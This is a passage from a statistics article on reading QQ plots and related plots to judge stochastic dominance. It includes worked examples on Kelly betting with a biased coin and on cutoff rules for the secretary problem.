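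If the output distributions are known exactly, the plot can be drawn without any runs by calculating both quantile functions on a grid of probabilities. The grid should include some probabilities very close to 0 and 1, because crossings often occur there.

As NIST notes, both coordinates of a point belong to the same quantile level p, but the axes do not show the value of p. A reader can find it by counting points from the lower left. With 200 runs of each rule, the tenth point is at about the 5th percentile. It is easier to mark a few levels on the plot, such as the 1st, 10th, 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles.

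### Which side of the line

A point lies above the line of equality when its vertical coordinate, Q_A(p), exceeds its horizontal coordinate, Q_B(p). If higher results are better, A dominates B exactly when no point lies below the line and at least one lies above it.

For running times and losses, lower results are better, so points below the line y = x favor A instead of B. If A's median time is 2 minutes and B's is 5, the point (5, 2) lies below the line, and A is faster at the median.

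| Position of the points | Higher is better | Lower is better |
|---|---|---|
| All on the line | Same distribution | Same distribution |
| None below, some above | A dominates | B dominates |
| None above, some below | B dominates | A dominates |
| Some above, some below | Neither dominates | Neither dominates |

A few points on the wrong side of the diagonal, anywhere on the plot, are enough to rule out dominance. *Comparing Two Samples Through Stochastic Dominance* (Arza, Ceberio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with error rates, where lower is better. Rule A's error is close to 0.05 with probability 0.489 and close to 0.07 with probability 0.511. Rule B's error is close to 0.06 with probability 0.511 and close to 0.08 with probability 0.489. On a QQ plot with B on the horizontal axis and A on the vertical, the points would form three clusters, near (0.06, 0.05), (0.06, 0.07) and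 (0.08, 0.07). The first and last are below the diagonal, where A is better. The middle cluster is above it and covers only the quantile levels from 0.489 to 0.511. That range includes the median, so A has the higher median error even though it has the lower mean error and is better at almost 98% of quantiles.

### Crossing and touching

A curve that crosses the line has points on both sides, so neither rule dominates. If a curve touches the line and turns back, all its other points can still be on one side, in which case one rule dominates.

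Suppose B's payoff is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so that Q_B(p) = p, and A's quantile function is Q_A(p) = p² + 1/4. The plot is the curve y = x² + 1/4, and its height above the line of equality is x² + 1/4 − x = (x − 1/2)². This is zero at x = 1/2 and positive everywhere else. The two rules therefore have the same median, and A dominates B because it has a higher payoff at every other quantile.

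Now suppose using A lowers its output by 0.01. The curve drops to y = x² + 0.24, which crosses the line at x = 0.4 and x = 0.6. B is now better between the 40th and 60th percentiles, so neither rule dominates. Noise in sampled data can easily shift the curve by this much, so a curve that appears to touch the line may actually cross it or never reach it.

The plot of two continuous distributions can cross the diagonal once, at (x\*, x\*), where both rules have the same probability of a result of x\* or less. Ledwina and Zagdański (2024), in *ODC and ROC curves, comparison curves, and stochastic dominance*, point out that one rule then dominates if we consider only results up to x\*, and the other if we consider only results above it. If the plot crosses the diagonal several times, one rule dominates in each range between neighbouring crossings.

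### The main shapes

If A's result has the same distribution as B's result plus a constant c, the plot is the straight line y = x + c, parallel to the line of equality. When the results are payoffs, A dominates B if c is positive. In NIST's example plot of two batches of ceramic strength measurements, the points are nearly but not quite parallel to the line of equality. Batch 1 has the higher values, but the gap between the batches grows between strengths of 525 and 625 and then shrinks.

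A straight line with a slope other than one means the two distributions have the same shape but different spreads. If the slope is 2, the distance between any two quantiles is twice as large for A as for B. Such a line is not parallel to the line of equality, so the two lines must cross, although the crossing may be outside the range of possible results.

A bend means that the distributions differ in shape. Suppose B leaves an investor uninsured, while A buys insurance at a cost of 1 that guarantees a final amount of at least 5. If B leaves x, A leaves the larger of x − 1 and 5. Because A's result is a continuous, non-decreasing function of B's, the QQ plot is the graph of that function. It is flat at a height of 5 until x = 6, then rises parallel to the line of equality, one unit below it. The plot crosses the line at (5, 5), so neither rule dominates if B can leave less than 5. If B never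 leaves less than 5, only the part on or below the line remains, and B dominates because the insurance never pays out more than it costs.

SAS Institute's *Interpretation of Quantile-Quantile and Probability Plots* (1999) lists common explanations for bends in plots with data on the vertical axis and a theoretical distribution on the horizontal axis. A slope that increases from left to right suggests that the data are skewed to the right, and a decreasing slope suggests a skew to the left. When the plot compares two rules, the bend describes the shape of A's distribution relative to B's, but it does not determine whether one rule dominates the other. For example, the curves y = x² + 1/4 and y = x² + 0.24 have the same bend, but only the first shows dominance.

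Tied results produce steps in the plot. In the die game from the first section, let B always keep the first roll, and let A keep a roll of 4 or more and otherwise reroll. The plot has nine distinct points: (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3), (2, 4), (3, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5), (5, 6) and (6, 6). None is below the line, so A dominates. Joining the points with straight segments can make the plot easier to follow. This cannot create a false crossing, because a segment between two points on the same side of the line stays on that side.

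With ties, one point can represent a large or small share of the probability. For example, if B keeps a 4 or more and A keeps only a 6, the plot has five distinct points on the line, five below it and one above it, at (5, 6). The point above the line accounts for only 2/36 of the quantile levels, those below for 13/36, and those on the line for 21/36. Making each point's area proportional to its share can show these differences. Despite its small share, the point at (5, 6) prevents B from dominating A, because A has a better chance of a 6.

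### Same shape, different spread

Many comparisons assume that both distributions are normal, or at least that they share some other shape. Let z(p) be the quantile function of the standard version of that shape, with location 0 and scale 1. The two rules' quantiles are then

Q_A(p) = μ_A + σ_A z(p) and Q_B(p) = μ_B + σ_B z(p),

where μ is the location and σ is the scale. For normal distributions, these are the mean and the standard deviation. Solving the second equation for z(p) and substituting into the first gives the equation of the plot:

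y = μ_A + (σ_A/σ_B)(x − μ_B).

This is a straight line with slope σ_A/σ_B. If the scales are equal, it is parallel to the line of equality and the rule with the higher location dominates in payoffs. If the scales differ, the quantiles are equal only where μ_A + σ_A z = μ_B + σ_B z, which means

z\* = (μ_A − μ_B)/(σ_B − σ_A).

If the shape is continuous and extends without limit in both directions, as the normal does, z(p) takes every real value as p goes from 0 to 1. So z(p) equals z\* for some p, the plot crosses the line once, and neither rule dominates. *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues, 2018) uses the same argument to show that one normal distribution dominates another only if their standard deviations are equal.

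The range has to be unbounded because otherwise the lines could cross at a value that neither rule can produce. If B is uniform between 0 and 1 and A is uniform between 1 and 3, the plot follows the line y = 1 + 2x. This line meets the line of equality at x = −1, but B's results start at 0, so the plot never reaches that point and A dominates. For two exponential distributions starting at zero with means of 1 and 2, the lines meet only at zero, and the distribution with the higher mean dominates when the results are payoffs.

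Suppose now that A is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and B is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.8. The plot is the line y = 0.5 + 1.25x, which crosses y = x at x = −2. This is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean for both rules, at the 0.6th percentile.

| Percentile | Rule B | Rule A | Side of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.47 | −2.59 | below |
| 0.6 | −2.00 | −2.00 | on the line |
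| 1 | −1.86 | −1.83 | above |
| 10 | −1.03 | −0.78 | above |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | above |
| 90 | 1.03 | 1.78 | above |
| 99 | 1.86 | 2.83 | above |

A plot of the 1st to 99th percentiles would have 99 points above the line and none below. A sample of 100 runs of each rule could also fail to show the crossing, since B is more likely than not to have no results below −2. But A is about 2.6 times as likely as B to give a result below −3, and about 12 times as likely to give one below −4, which matters if a result of −4 means ruin.

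Now let the means be 1 and 0 and the standard deviations 1 and 0.9. The line is y = 1 + 1.11x, and z\* is 1/(0.9 − 1) = −10. The line crosses y = x at x = −9, ten standard deviations below each rule's mean. The probability of a result this low is less than one in 10²³, so a computer that ran rule B a billion times a second would produce one about every four million years.

Strictly speaking, neither rule dominates in either example, so by the utility theorem at least one increasing utility function favors B in each. We can calculate how cautious a person must be to prefer B for one common family, u(x) = −e^(−kx), where a larger k means more aversion to risk. With these functions, a normally distributed payoff is worth the same as a sure payment of μ − kσ²/2. In the first example, B is better when k is above 2.8. Such a person would rather accept a sure loss of 0.9 than take rule A, which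 has a mean gain of 0.5. In the second example, k must be above 10.5, and the person would rather accept a sure loss of 4.3 than take A, which has a mean gain of 1. Few people are that cautious. Real payoffs are also unlikely to follow the normal formula ten standard deviations from the mean, so the second crossing has little practical importance.

Crossings can also be close to the middle. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues compare an old training programme for athletes, whose results are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a new one that has mean 0.337 and standard deviation 1.5. The crossing is at the 25th percentile, so the new programme gives a worse result at every quantile below that, despite its higher mean. They describe this as worse results for 25% of athletes, which is correct if every athlete keeps the same rank under both programmes. If ranks change, the share who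 do worse could be different, even though the QQ plot would be the same.

The crossing moves to the upper end if the rule with the higher mean has the smaller spread. If A has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8, and B has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the crossing is at the 99.4th percentile. B is better only among the best 0.6% of results.

### CDFs, quantile differences and the PP plot

Three other plots contain the same information about dominance but make different parts of it easy to see. The easiest to explain is an overlay of the two CDFs. This plot goes back to Wilk and Gnanadesikan (1968), and Fisher (1983) uses it in *Graphical Methods in Nonparametric Statistics* to explain the others. A horizontal line at height p meets the two curves at Q_A(p) and Q_B(p), which are the coordinates of a point on the QQ plot. A vertical line at x meets them at F_A(x) and F_B(x), the coordinates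 of a point on the probability-probability (PP) plot.

| Plot | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | A dominates in payoffs if |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQ plot | Q_B(p) | Q_A(p) | no point is below y = x and some are above |
| Overlaid CDFs | result x | F_A(x) and F_B(x) | A's curve is never above B's and is somewhere below |
| Shift function | B's result x | Q_A(F_B(x)) − x | the curve is never below 0 and is somewhere above |
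| PP plot | F_B(x) | F_A(x) | no point is above the diagonal and some are below |

Overlaid CDFs are best for comparing rules at a particular threshold. The heights of the two curves at 50, for example, are the probabilities that each rule leaves a bettor with 50 or less. But the curves are squeezed together near 0 and 1, so crossings in the tails are hard to see. The QQ plot is better for the tails because it measures differences in units of the result instead of probability. In the first normal example, the gap between the CDFs below the crossing is never more than 0.0006, which is about a twentieth of a millimetre on a chart 10 centimetres high. On a QQ plot of the same size, with axes from −3 to 3, the point at the 0.1th percentile is about 2 millimetres below the line.

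The QQ plot is less useful when the results vary widely but the rules differ little. If payoffs range from 0 to 10,000 and A is ahead by 20, the points are almost indistinguishable from the line. Plotting the difference between the quantiles solves this. Doksum (1974), in *Empirical Probability Plots and Statistical Inference for Nonlinear Models*, defined what is now called the shift function. In the notation used here, it is

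Δ(x) = Q_A(F_B(x)) − x.

For a result x of rule B, the shift function Δ(x) is rule A's result at the same quantile level, minus x. Doksum showed that, for continuous distributions, Δ is essentially the only function for which X + Δ(X) has A's distribution when X has B's. Δ(x) is also the vertical distance from the line of equality to the QQ plot, so Tiwari, Lu and Wells (1994) note in *Inference for Shift Functions in the Two-Sample Problem With Right-Censored Data* that it can be used to find where two CDFs cross.

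Doksum and Sievers, in *Plotting with confidence*, use the shift function to ask whether a treatment is beneficial at every level of response and, if not, at which levels it is. The shift function is a horizontal line if A's distribution is B's moved by a constant, and a sloping line if the distributions have the same shape but different spreads. In the first normal example, Δ(x) = 0.5 + 0.25x, which is negative below −2. Doksum and Sievers illustrate their method with samples from two normal distributions, with means 0 and 1 and standard deviations 1 and 2 respectively. The true shift function is 1 + x, which is negative below −1, the 16th percentile. They draw confidence bands around the estimated function, which help to distinguish a real crossing from sampling noise.

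The Tukey mean-difference plot puts the average of the two quantiles on the horizontal axis and their difference on the vertical axis. *Risk factors for childhood obesity* uses it to compare the body mass index of children who were exposed to a risk factor with that of children who were not. If the 10th percentiles are 21 and 20, the plot has a point at (20.5, 1). A curve that starts at zero and rises to the right means the groups differ only in the upper quantiles. A third version plots Q_A(p) − Q_B(p) against p. This shows the quantile level of a crossing directly and also works with tied results, where F_B(x) skips some levels.

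The PP plot compares probabilities and is also called the ordinal dominance curve, which Ledwina and Zagdański trace to Bamber in 1975. Dominance appears on the opposite side of the diagonal from a QQ plot, because the better rule has the lower CDF. Someone who mistakes a PP plot for a QQ plot will therefore choose the wrong rule. Dewan and Kochar (2013), in *Some New Applications of P–P Plots*, state that for continuous distributions, one variable is stochastically larger than another exactly when the plot of its CDF against the other's never rises above the 45-degree line. The axes of a PP plot always run from 0 to 1, which helps to identify it.

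An advantage of the PP plot is that the area under it is the probability that A's result is lower than B's when the two are independent. The area above it is the probability that A's result is higher, which is 65% in the first normal example. The PP plot also stays the same if we replace wealth with its logarithm, or apply any other strictly increasing function to both rules' results. Such a change can bend a QQ plot, but each point stays on the same side of the line, so the conclusion about dominance does not change.

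SAS Institute's *Comparison of P-P Plots and Q-Q Plots* (1999) recommends PP plots for seeing differences where results are most common. PP plots show the tails poorly, because the curve normally begins at (0, 0) and ends at (1, 1) whatever the tails look like. In the first normal example, the PP plot is 0.19 below the diagonal at B's median but only 0.0005 above it at B's 0.1th percentile, a ratio of about 400 to 1. Ledwina and Zagdański propose dividing the distance from the diagonal by √(p(1 − p)), which gives more weight to the tails. This reduces the ratio to about 25 to 1, so the crossing is still faint but much easier to see.

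### Common misreadings

Many programs add a line to a QQ plot, but it is often fitted to the points and is not the line of equality. A fitted line is useful for checking whether data follow a theoretical distribution. As SAS Institute explains, the intercept and slope of the reference line on such a plot are the location and scale of that distribution. In the first normal example, the fitted line is y = 0.5 + 1.25x and every point is on it, so comparing the points with this line does not show which rule is better. If a line passes through any point whose two coordinates are unequal, it is not the line of equality. The line of equality passes through (1, 1) and (2, 2), even if the axes have different scales and it does not look like a 45-degree line.

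A related mistake is to take a straight plot as evidence of dominance. A straight plot shows only that the distributions have the same shape. If that shape is unbounded, dominance also requires a slope of exactly one. A gap between the points and the line of equality that steadily narrows towards one end of the plot is therefore a sign that dominance fails. If the gap shrinks from 0.5 at B's median to 0.25 one unit lower, it will reach zero after one more unit, even if the data don't extend that far.

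Swapping the axes reflects the plot in the line of equality. Points above the line move below it, and a slope of 1.25 becomes 0.8. A reader who doesn't notice the swap will choose the wrong rule, but will still be right about whether the plot crosses the line, because reflection keeps each crossing at the same quantile. The mistake is easy to make because conventions differ. NIST puts the first data set on the vertical axis, while many definitions list its quantiles as the first coordinate, which normally means the horizontal axis. *Too much information*, a study of programs that solve logical satisfiability problems, defines the plot of F and G as the points (F⁻¹(p), G⁻¹(p)). It then gives the slope as σ when F⁻¹(p) = μ + σG⁻¹(p). With the first coordinate on the horizontal axis, the slope is 1/σ. A reader can quickly check the axes by calculating both medians from the data and finding that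 point on the plot, as long as the medians differ.

People also mistake crossing densities for crossing CDFs. In *About stochastic dominance analysis*, Cox (2008) answered a researcher who had compared crop yields on farms with and without soil conservation. The estimated density curves crossed, which seemed to leave the question of dominance unresolved. Cox replied that two different densities must cross somewhere, because the area under each is 1 and so neither can be higher everywhere. He suggested comparing the two distributions directly with a QQ plot.

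If the densities cross exactly once, one distribution must dominate. Suppose A's density is lower than B's to the left of the crossing and higher to the right. F_A then falls increasingly below F_B up to the crossing, after which the gap shrinks to zero as both approach 1. F_A is therefore never above F_B, so A dominates in payoffs. For example, two normal distributions with means 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1 have densities that cross at 0.5, but their CDFs never cross.

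If two densities cross twice, their CDFs may cross only once. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues plot a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 alongside one with mean 1 and variance 6. The densities cross at about −1.75 and 1.35, and the CDFs cross between these points, at about −0.69. Only the CDF crossing rules out dominance, and only that crossing appears on the QQ plot. On each side of it, the vertical gap between the CDFs is largest where the densities cross.

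## Worked example with payoffs: betting a fixed share of wealth

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and a bettor can bet on it ten times at even money, so a winning bet earns as much as the stake. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money, and we compare rules by wealth after the tenth bet. A fixed-share rule stakes the same share f of current wealth on heads each time.

For *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 quantitatively trained young people $25 each and let them bet on the same coin for half an hour. About 30% lost all of it. Someone who stakes a fixed share below 1 can't go bust, provided money is infinitely divisible. Dominance rules out some choices in this game, but it doesn't help with choosing the share. Staking 0.2 on heads dominates staking 0.2 on tails, because it makes a high number of wins more likely and wealth rises with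 the number of wins.

### The Kelly share

Each win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After w wins in n bets, wealth is

(1 + f)^w (1 − f)^(n − w),

whatever the order of the wins and losses. The natural logarithm of this product is a sum with one term per bet. Over many bets, about 60% of the terms are ln(1 + f) and 40% are ln(1 − f), so the average growth in log wealth per bet approaches

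g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The slope of g is 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), which is zero at f = 0.2. This is the Kelly share, which maximizes expected log wealth and equals 2p − 1 for even-money bets won with probability p. At f = 0.2, g is 0.0201, so typical wealth grows by about 2% per bet. At f = 0.4, g is −0.0024, so typical wealth slowly shrinks even though every bet has a positive expected return.

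The rule comes from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), a paper on communication theory in which a gambler receives tips over a noisy wire. Kelly used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, not because the gambler values money that way. The rule depends on reinvestment. A gambler who can bet only one dollar a week, without reinvesting the winnings, should maximize expected money instead. Kelly showed that in a game without end, a gambler who uses the Kelly share will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone using a different fixed share and stay ahead. But Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

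### Final wealth after ten bets

| Wins | Probability | Wealth if f = 0.2 | Wealth if f = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.11 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.24 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.36 | 0.077 |
| 4 | 0.111 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.201 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.251 | 1.22 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.215 | 1.83 | 2.28 |
| 8 | 0.121 | 2.75 | 5.31 |
| 9 | 0.040 | 4.13 | 12.40 |
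| 10 | 0.006 | 6.19 | 28.93 |

Under both rules, wealth rises with every additional win, so each row of the table gives one point on the QQ plot. With f = 0.2 on the horizontal axis and f = 0.4 on the vertical, the point for six wins is (1.22, 0.98), below the line of equality, and the point for seven wins is (1.83, 2.28), above it. The plot crosses the line between six and seven wins, so neither share dominates. The larger share yields more wealth in the best 38% of outcomes and less in the other 62%.

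On ordinary axes, the points for few wins crowd together near zero. Taking logarithms of both axes spreads them out and keeps each point on the same side of the line of equality. All eleven points then lie on a straight line with a slope of about 2.1, which crosses the line of equality at a wealth of 1.50.

The better share depends on which threshold the bettor cares about. The chance of finishing with more than the original 1 unit is 63% with f = 0.2 and 38% with f = 0.4. The chance of at least doubling it is 17% with the smaller share and 38% with the larger. The chance of losing more than half of it is 5% with the smaller share and 37% with the larger.

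Mean wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.2f per bet, so after ten bets mean wealth is 1.04¹⁰ = 1.48 for f = 0.2 and 1.08¹⁰ = 2.16 for f = 0.4. The mean is highest at f = 1, where it is 6.19. But a bettor who stakes everything each time has a 0.006 probability of finishing with 1,024 and otherwise finishes with nothing. Ranking the shares by their means would therefore select a rule that leads to ruin more than 99% of the time.

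### Why no fixed share dominates another

If two shares f and g satisfy 0 ≤ f < g ≤ 1, neither dominates the other, for any number of bets n and any probability of winning strictly between 0 and 1. If every bet loses, f leaves (1 − f)^n, which is more than (1 − g)^n. If every bet wins, g leaves (1 + g)^n, which is more than (1 + f)^n. Both runs have positive probability, so g has a lower worst case and a higher best case than f, which rules out dominance in either direction.

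The proof holds even when the bets are unfavorable. If the coin landed heads only 40% of the time, staking nothing would still not dominate staking 0.2, because someone who stakes 0.2 can finish with more than 1 and someone who stakes nothing cannot. The proof also holds for any n, so playing longer doesn't produce dominance.

The curves also cross only once. An extra win multiplies the ratio of the larger share's wealth to the smaller share's by the same factor, which is greater than 1, so the larger share takes the lead at some number of wins and then keeps it. Butler (2019), who analyzes the same coin, plots wealth against the fraction of bets won and points out that the curves for two shares meet at a single fraction. For 0.2 and 0.4, the fraction r at which they meet satisfies

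r ln(1.4/1.2) = (1 − r) ln(0.8/0.6),

which gives r = 0.651. It is the same for any number of bets.

### Does Kelly betting maximize every quantile?

Defenders of the Kelly rule sometimes make a claim that sounds like dominance. Demski (2021), in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, quotes John Wentworth's claim that maximizing median wealth, or any other fixed quantile of wealth, leads to the Kelly rule. A rule with the highest wealth at every quantile would dominate every rule with a different output distribution. Demski replies that optimizing all quantiles at once would be a good principle but is not possible in general.

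Demski is clearly right for ten bets. *Exact Finite-Horizon Quantile Kelly for Repeated Multi-Outcome Events* (Long, 2026) works out the best fixed share for each quantile. If a quantile corresponds to m wins in n even-money bets, the best share is 2m/n − 1, or zero if that is negative. This is the Kelly formula with the fraction of wins at that quantile in place of the true probability of winning. In the ten-bet game, six different shares are each best at some quantile.

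| Quantile level | Wins at that level | Best fixed share | Wealth with that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.367 | 0 to 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.367 to 0.618 | 6 | 0.2 | 1.22 |
| 0.618 to 0.833 | 7 | 0.4 | 2.28 |
| 0.833 to 0.954 | 8 | 0.6 | 6.87 |
| 0.954 to 0.994 | 9 | 0.8 | 39.67 |
| above 0.994 | 10 | 1 | 1,024 |

The Kelly share is best at only about a quarter of the quantile levels, and not betting is best at more than a third.

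The median outcome is six wins, so the Kelly share maximizes median wealth here. Ethier (2004) argues that this is a desirable property of Kelly betting and shows that it holds quite generally. The property is exact when the expected number of wins is a whole number, as with ten bets. With three bets, the median outcome is two wins, and the share that maximizes median wealth is 1/3 by Long's formula.

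Wentworth's claim becomes more accurate as the number of bets grows. The fraction of wins at any fixed quantile approaches 0.6, so the best share for that quantile approaches 0.2. For the 90th percentile, the best share is 0.6 with 10 bets, 0.32 with 100, 0.24 with 1,000 and 0.21 with 10,000. For the 10th percentile, the best shares for the same numbers of bets are 0, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.19. Long proves that the best share for each fixed quantile converges to the Kelly share, and that the growth rate at that quantile converges to the Kelly growth rate.

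The amount of money does not converge in the same way. At the 90th percentile, the best share leaves 2.5 times as much as the Kelly share after 10 bets, and about 2.3 times as much after 10,000. Over such a long run, a constant factor has almost no effect on the growth rate per bet. The Kelly share therefore maximizes every fixed quantile of the growth rate in the long run, but not every fixed quantile of wealth.

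Comparing shares of 0.2 and 0.4 shows how both sides can be right. Betting the larger share leaves more wealth only if more than 65.1% of the bets win, which becomes less likely as the number of bets grows.

| Bets | Wins needed for 0.4 to be ahead | Probability | Median wealth, 0.2 and 0.4 | Mean wealth, 0.2 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.38 | 1.22 and 0.98 | 1.48 and 2.16 |
| 100 | 66 | 0.13 | 7.5 and 0.78 | 51 and 2,200 |
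| 1,000 | 652 | 0.0004 | 560 million and 0.09 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ and 2.7 × 10³³ |

At any fixed quantile level below 1, such as 0.99 or 0.9999, the Kelly share eventually gets ahead of a share of 0.4 as the number of bets grows. But for any number of bets, 0.4 is still ahead at some higher levels, so the crossing moves towards the top of the distribution and never disappears. This is compatible with Kelly's theorem about getting ahead and staying ahead, because the number of bets it takes to get ahead for good varies from run to run and has no upper limit.

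### Rules that vary the stake

So far we have compared only fixed shares. He, Jiang and Kou (2020), in *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization*, note that Ethier's result about the median is also limited to portfolios that stay constant over time. A bettor who can vary the stake can do much better at any chosen quantile. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, and at even money the bettor can arrange to finish with any non-negative amount on each, as long as the plain average of these amounts is 1. To maximize the median, the bettor picks the most likely sequences until their total probability reaches one half, which takes 275 of them, and divides the 1,024 units equally among them. The median is then 3.72, three times the median with the Kelly share, but the bettor is left with nothing almost half the time.

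This illustrates another of Demski's objections, that maximizing the median is a poor principle because it ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. He and colleagues find a similar problem in a model of continuous trading, where the strategy that maximizes the median from the outset can involve arbitrarily large risky holdings. They also point out that an investor who reconsiders partway through, still aiming for the highest median, will generally want to change the plan.

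Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, gives the Kelly rule a stronger defence, which does cover rules that vary the stake. For each target, Breiman compares the Kelly bettor's chance of reaching it in n bets with the best chance under any rule. For a favorable coin at even money, the largest gap between these two chances, over all targets, shrinks to zero as n grows. So for any ε > 0, once n is large enough, the Kelly rule's CDF is at most ε above any other rule's at every threshold, whereas dominance would require it never to be above.

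The gap can take many bets to close. With ten bets, the best possible chance of doubling one's money is 73%, and the Kelly bettor's chance is 17%. With 1,000 bets, some rule has a 51% chance of reaching 7.3 billion times the starting wealth, while the Kelly rule has a 34% chance. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, a paper on maximizing expected log wealth, likewise finds that the long run "can be quite long" for risky ventures, but that the log strategy can "virtually dominate" after a moderate number of plays when risk is low.

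### Samuelson's objection and Ziemba's reply

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted that the Kelly bettor nearly always wins in the long run. He writes in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979) that someone who maximizes mean log wealth will beat him "with odds that go to one" as the number of plays grows. He objected to the conclusion that everyone should therefore bet that way. *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971) disputes the belief that, over a long enough sequence, maximizing expected log wealth comes close to maximizing expected utility for people with other utility functions.

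For someone whose utility is the square root of wealth, each bet multiplies expected utility by 1.0150 at the Kelly share of 0.2 and by 1.0198 at a share of 0.4. After ten bets, expected utility is 1.16 with the Kelly share and 1.22 with the larger share. After 1,000 bets, it is more than 100 times as high with the larger share, even though that share is ahead with a probability of only 0.0004. Wealth in those rare cases is so large that it outweighs everything else. As the number of bets grows, the probability that the larger share leaves this person with less wealth approaches one, but its advantage in expected utility keeps growing.

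In the late 1960s, Samuelson and the economist Jan Mossin showed that people whose utility function is a power of wealth should stake the same share at every bet, however many bets remain. In the 60% game, the best share for the square-root function is 0.385. For the more cautious function −1/wealth, it is 0.101, about half the Kelly share. Every share strictly between 0 and 1 is the unique best choice for some power function. By the utility theorem, no rule can dominate any of these shares, even a rule that varies its stakes.

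William Ziemba, a longtime advocate of Kelly betting, answered Samuelson in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016). Samuelson had written to him that Kelly's rule never produces a "dominating" retirement nest egg, however long the run. Ziemba replies, "I agree completely," and supports the point with a simulation by Ziemba and Hausch. Each of its 1,000 trials starts with a wealth of 1,000 and consists of 700 bets. Every bet returns 1.14 on average for each 1 staked. Full Kelly betting stakes the Kelly share of wealth, and half Kelly stakes half as much.

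| Final wealth above | Full Kelly, trials out of 1,000 | Half Kelly, trials out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 916 | 990 |
| 1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| 10,000 | 598 | 480 |
| 50,000 | 302 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 166 | 1 |

Half Kelly is more likely to exceed the two lower thresholds, and full Kelly is more likely to exceed the three higher ones. The worst full Kelly trial ended with 18, a loss of more than 98%, after 700 favorable bets. The worst half Kelly trial ended with 145.

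Ziemba also agrees that the Kelly rule maximizes expected utility only for people with logarithmic utility, and says its proponents never claimed otherwise. He defends it as a practical rule for investors who will make many favorable bets and want high long-run growth. Those who want more security can stake a fraction of the Kelly share. Ziemba cites Harry Markowitz's suggestion that the Kelly rule is the best choice in the long run for people whose utility depends on the growth rate they achieve. If their utility depends on final wealth and isn't logarithmic, the rule's disadvantage may never go away. Ziemba and Samuelson therefore disagree little about the mathematics, and mainly about how many investors have goals that the Kelly rule serves well.

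Ziemba calls staking more than the Kelly share "dominated", but he is comparing rules by their growth rate and by a measure of security, such as the probability of doubling one's wealth before halving it. Both get worse as the stake rises above the Kelly share. In the 60% game, staking 0.4 is therefore worse than staking 0.2 on both measures. It is still undominated in the first-order sense, and it is close to the best share for someone with square-root utility.

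People with other resources may also have reason to stake more than the Kelly share of their savings. *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* (2026) argues that the usual calculation is too cautious for young people, because it treats losing their savings as infinitely bad even though they still have future earnings and perhaps a family to fall back on. For example, a person with logarithmic utility whose future earnings are worth as much as their savings should stake 0.2 of the two combined on the first toss, which is 0.4 of their savings.

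Stiffelman (2026), in *Investing is Compression*, goes further than Ziemba and calls Kelly betting objectively optimal, partly on the grounds that it minimizes the risk of ruin and is competitively optimal even over the short term. Stiffelman credits the competition result to the information theorist Tom Cover. That result does not make a Kelly bettor likely to win every short contest. On a single toss, a rival who stakes 0.4 has a 0.6 probability of finishing ahead of a Kelly bettor who stakes 0.2 on the same toss. Whether Kelly betting minimizes the risk of ruin depends on what counts as ruin. Any fixed share below 1 avoids losing everything, but the probability of losing more than half over ten bets is about 5% with the Kelly share and 0.2% with half that share.

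## Worked example with stopping times: search rules and running times

Unlike a betting rule, whose one obvious result is final wealth, a rule for when to stop searching has at least two results, the length of the search and the quality of what it finds. One search rule can dominate another on one of these but not the other, as the secretary problem shows. An employer interviews 100 candidates in random order and can rank each one only against those already seen. After each interview, the employer must hire the candidate or reject them for good.

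Ferguson (1989), in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, traces the problem's first appearance in print to Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column of February 1960. In the standard version, the employer succeeds only by hiring the best candidate. The best rule is to reject the first r candidates and hire the next one who is better than all the earlier ones. If there is no such candidate, the employer must hire the last one. With 100 candidates, the best cutoff is r = 37, which we compare with r = 10.

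### How long the search lasts

Suppose the employer has seen t candidates, where t is between r and 99. The search is still going exactly when nobody after the first r has beaten all their predecessors, which means that the best of the t candidates is among the first r. Because the order is random, that candidate is equally likely to be in any of the t positions. If T is the number of interviews, then

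P(T > t) = r/t for t from r to 99.

The probability that an employer with cutoff r is still searching after t interviews is 1 for t below r and 0 for t = 100. After 50 interviews, for example, it is 0.20 for a cutoff of 10 and 0.74 for a cutoff of 37.

If fewer interviews are better, cutoff 10 dominates cutoff 37. The probability of still searching after t interviews is 10/t under cutoff 10 for t from 10 to 99, while under cutoff 37 it is 1 up to t = 36 and 37/t from 37 to 99. Comparing the quantiles gives the same result.

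| Quantile level | Interviews, cutoff 10 | Interviews, cutoff 37 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 12 | 42 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 74 |
| 0.60 | 25 | 93 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 100 |

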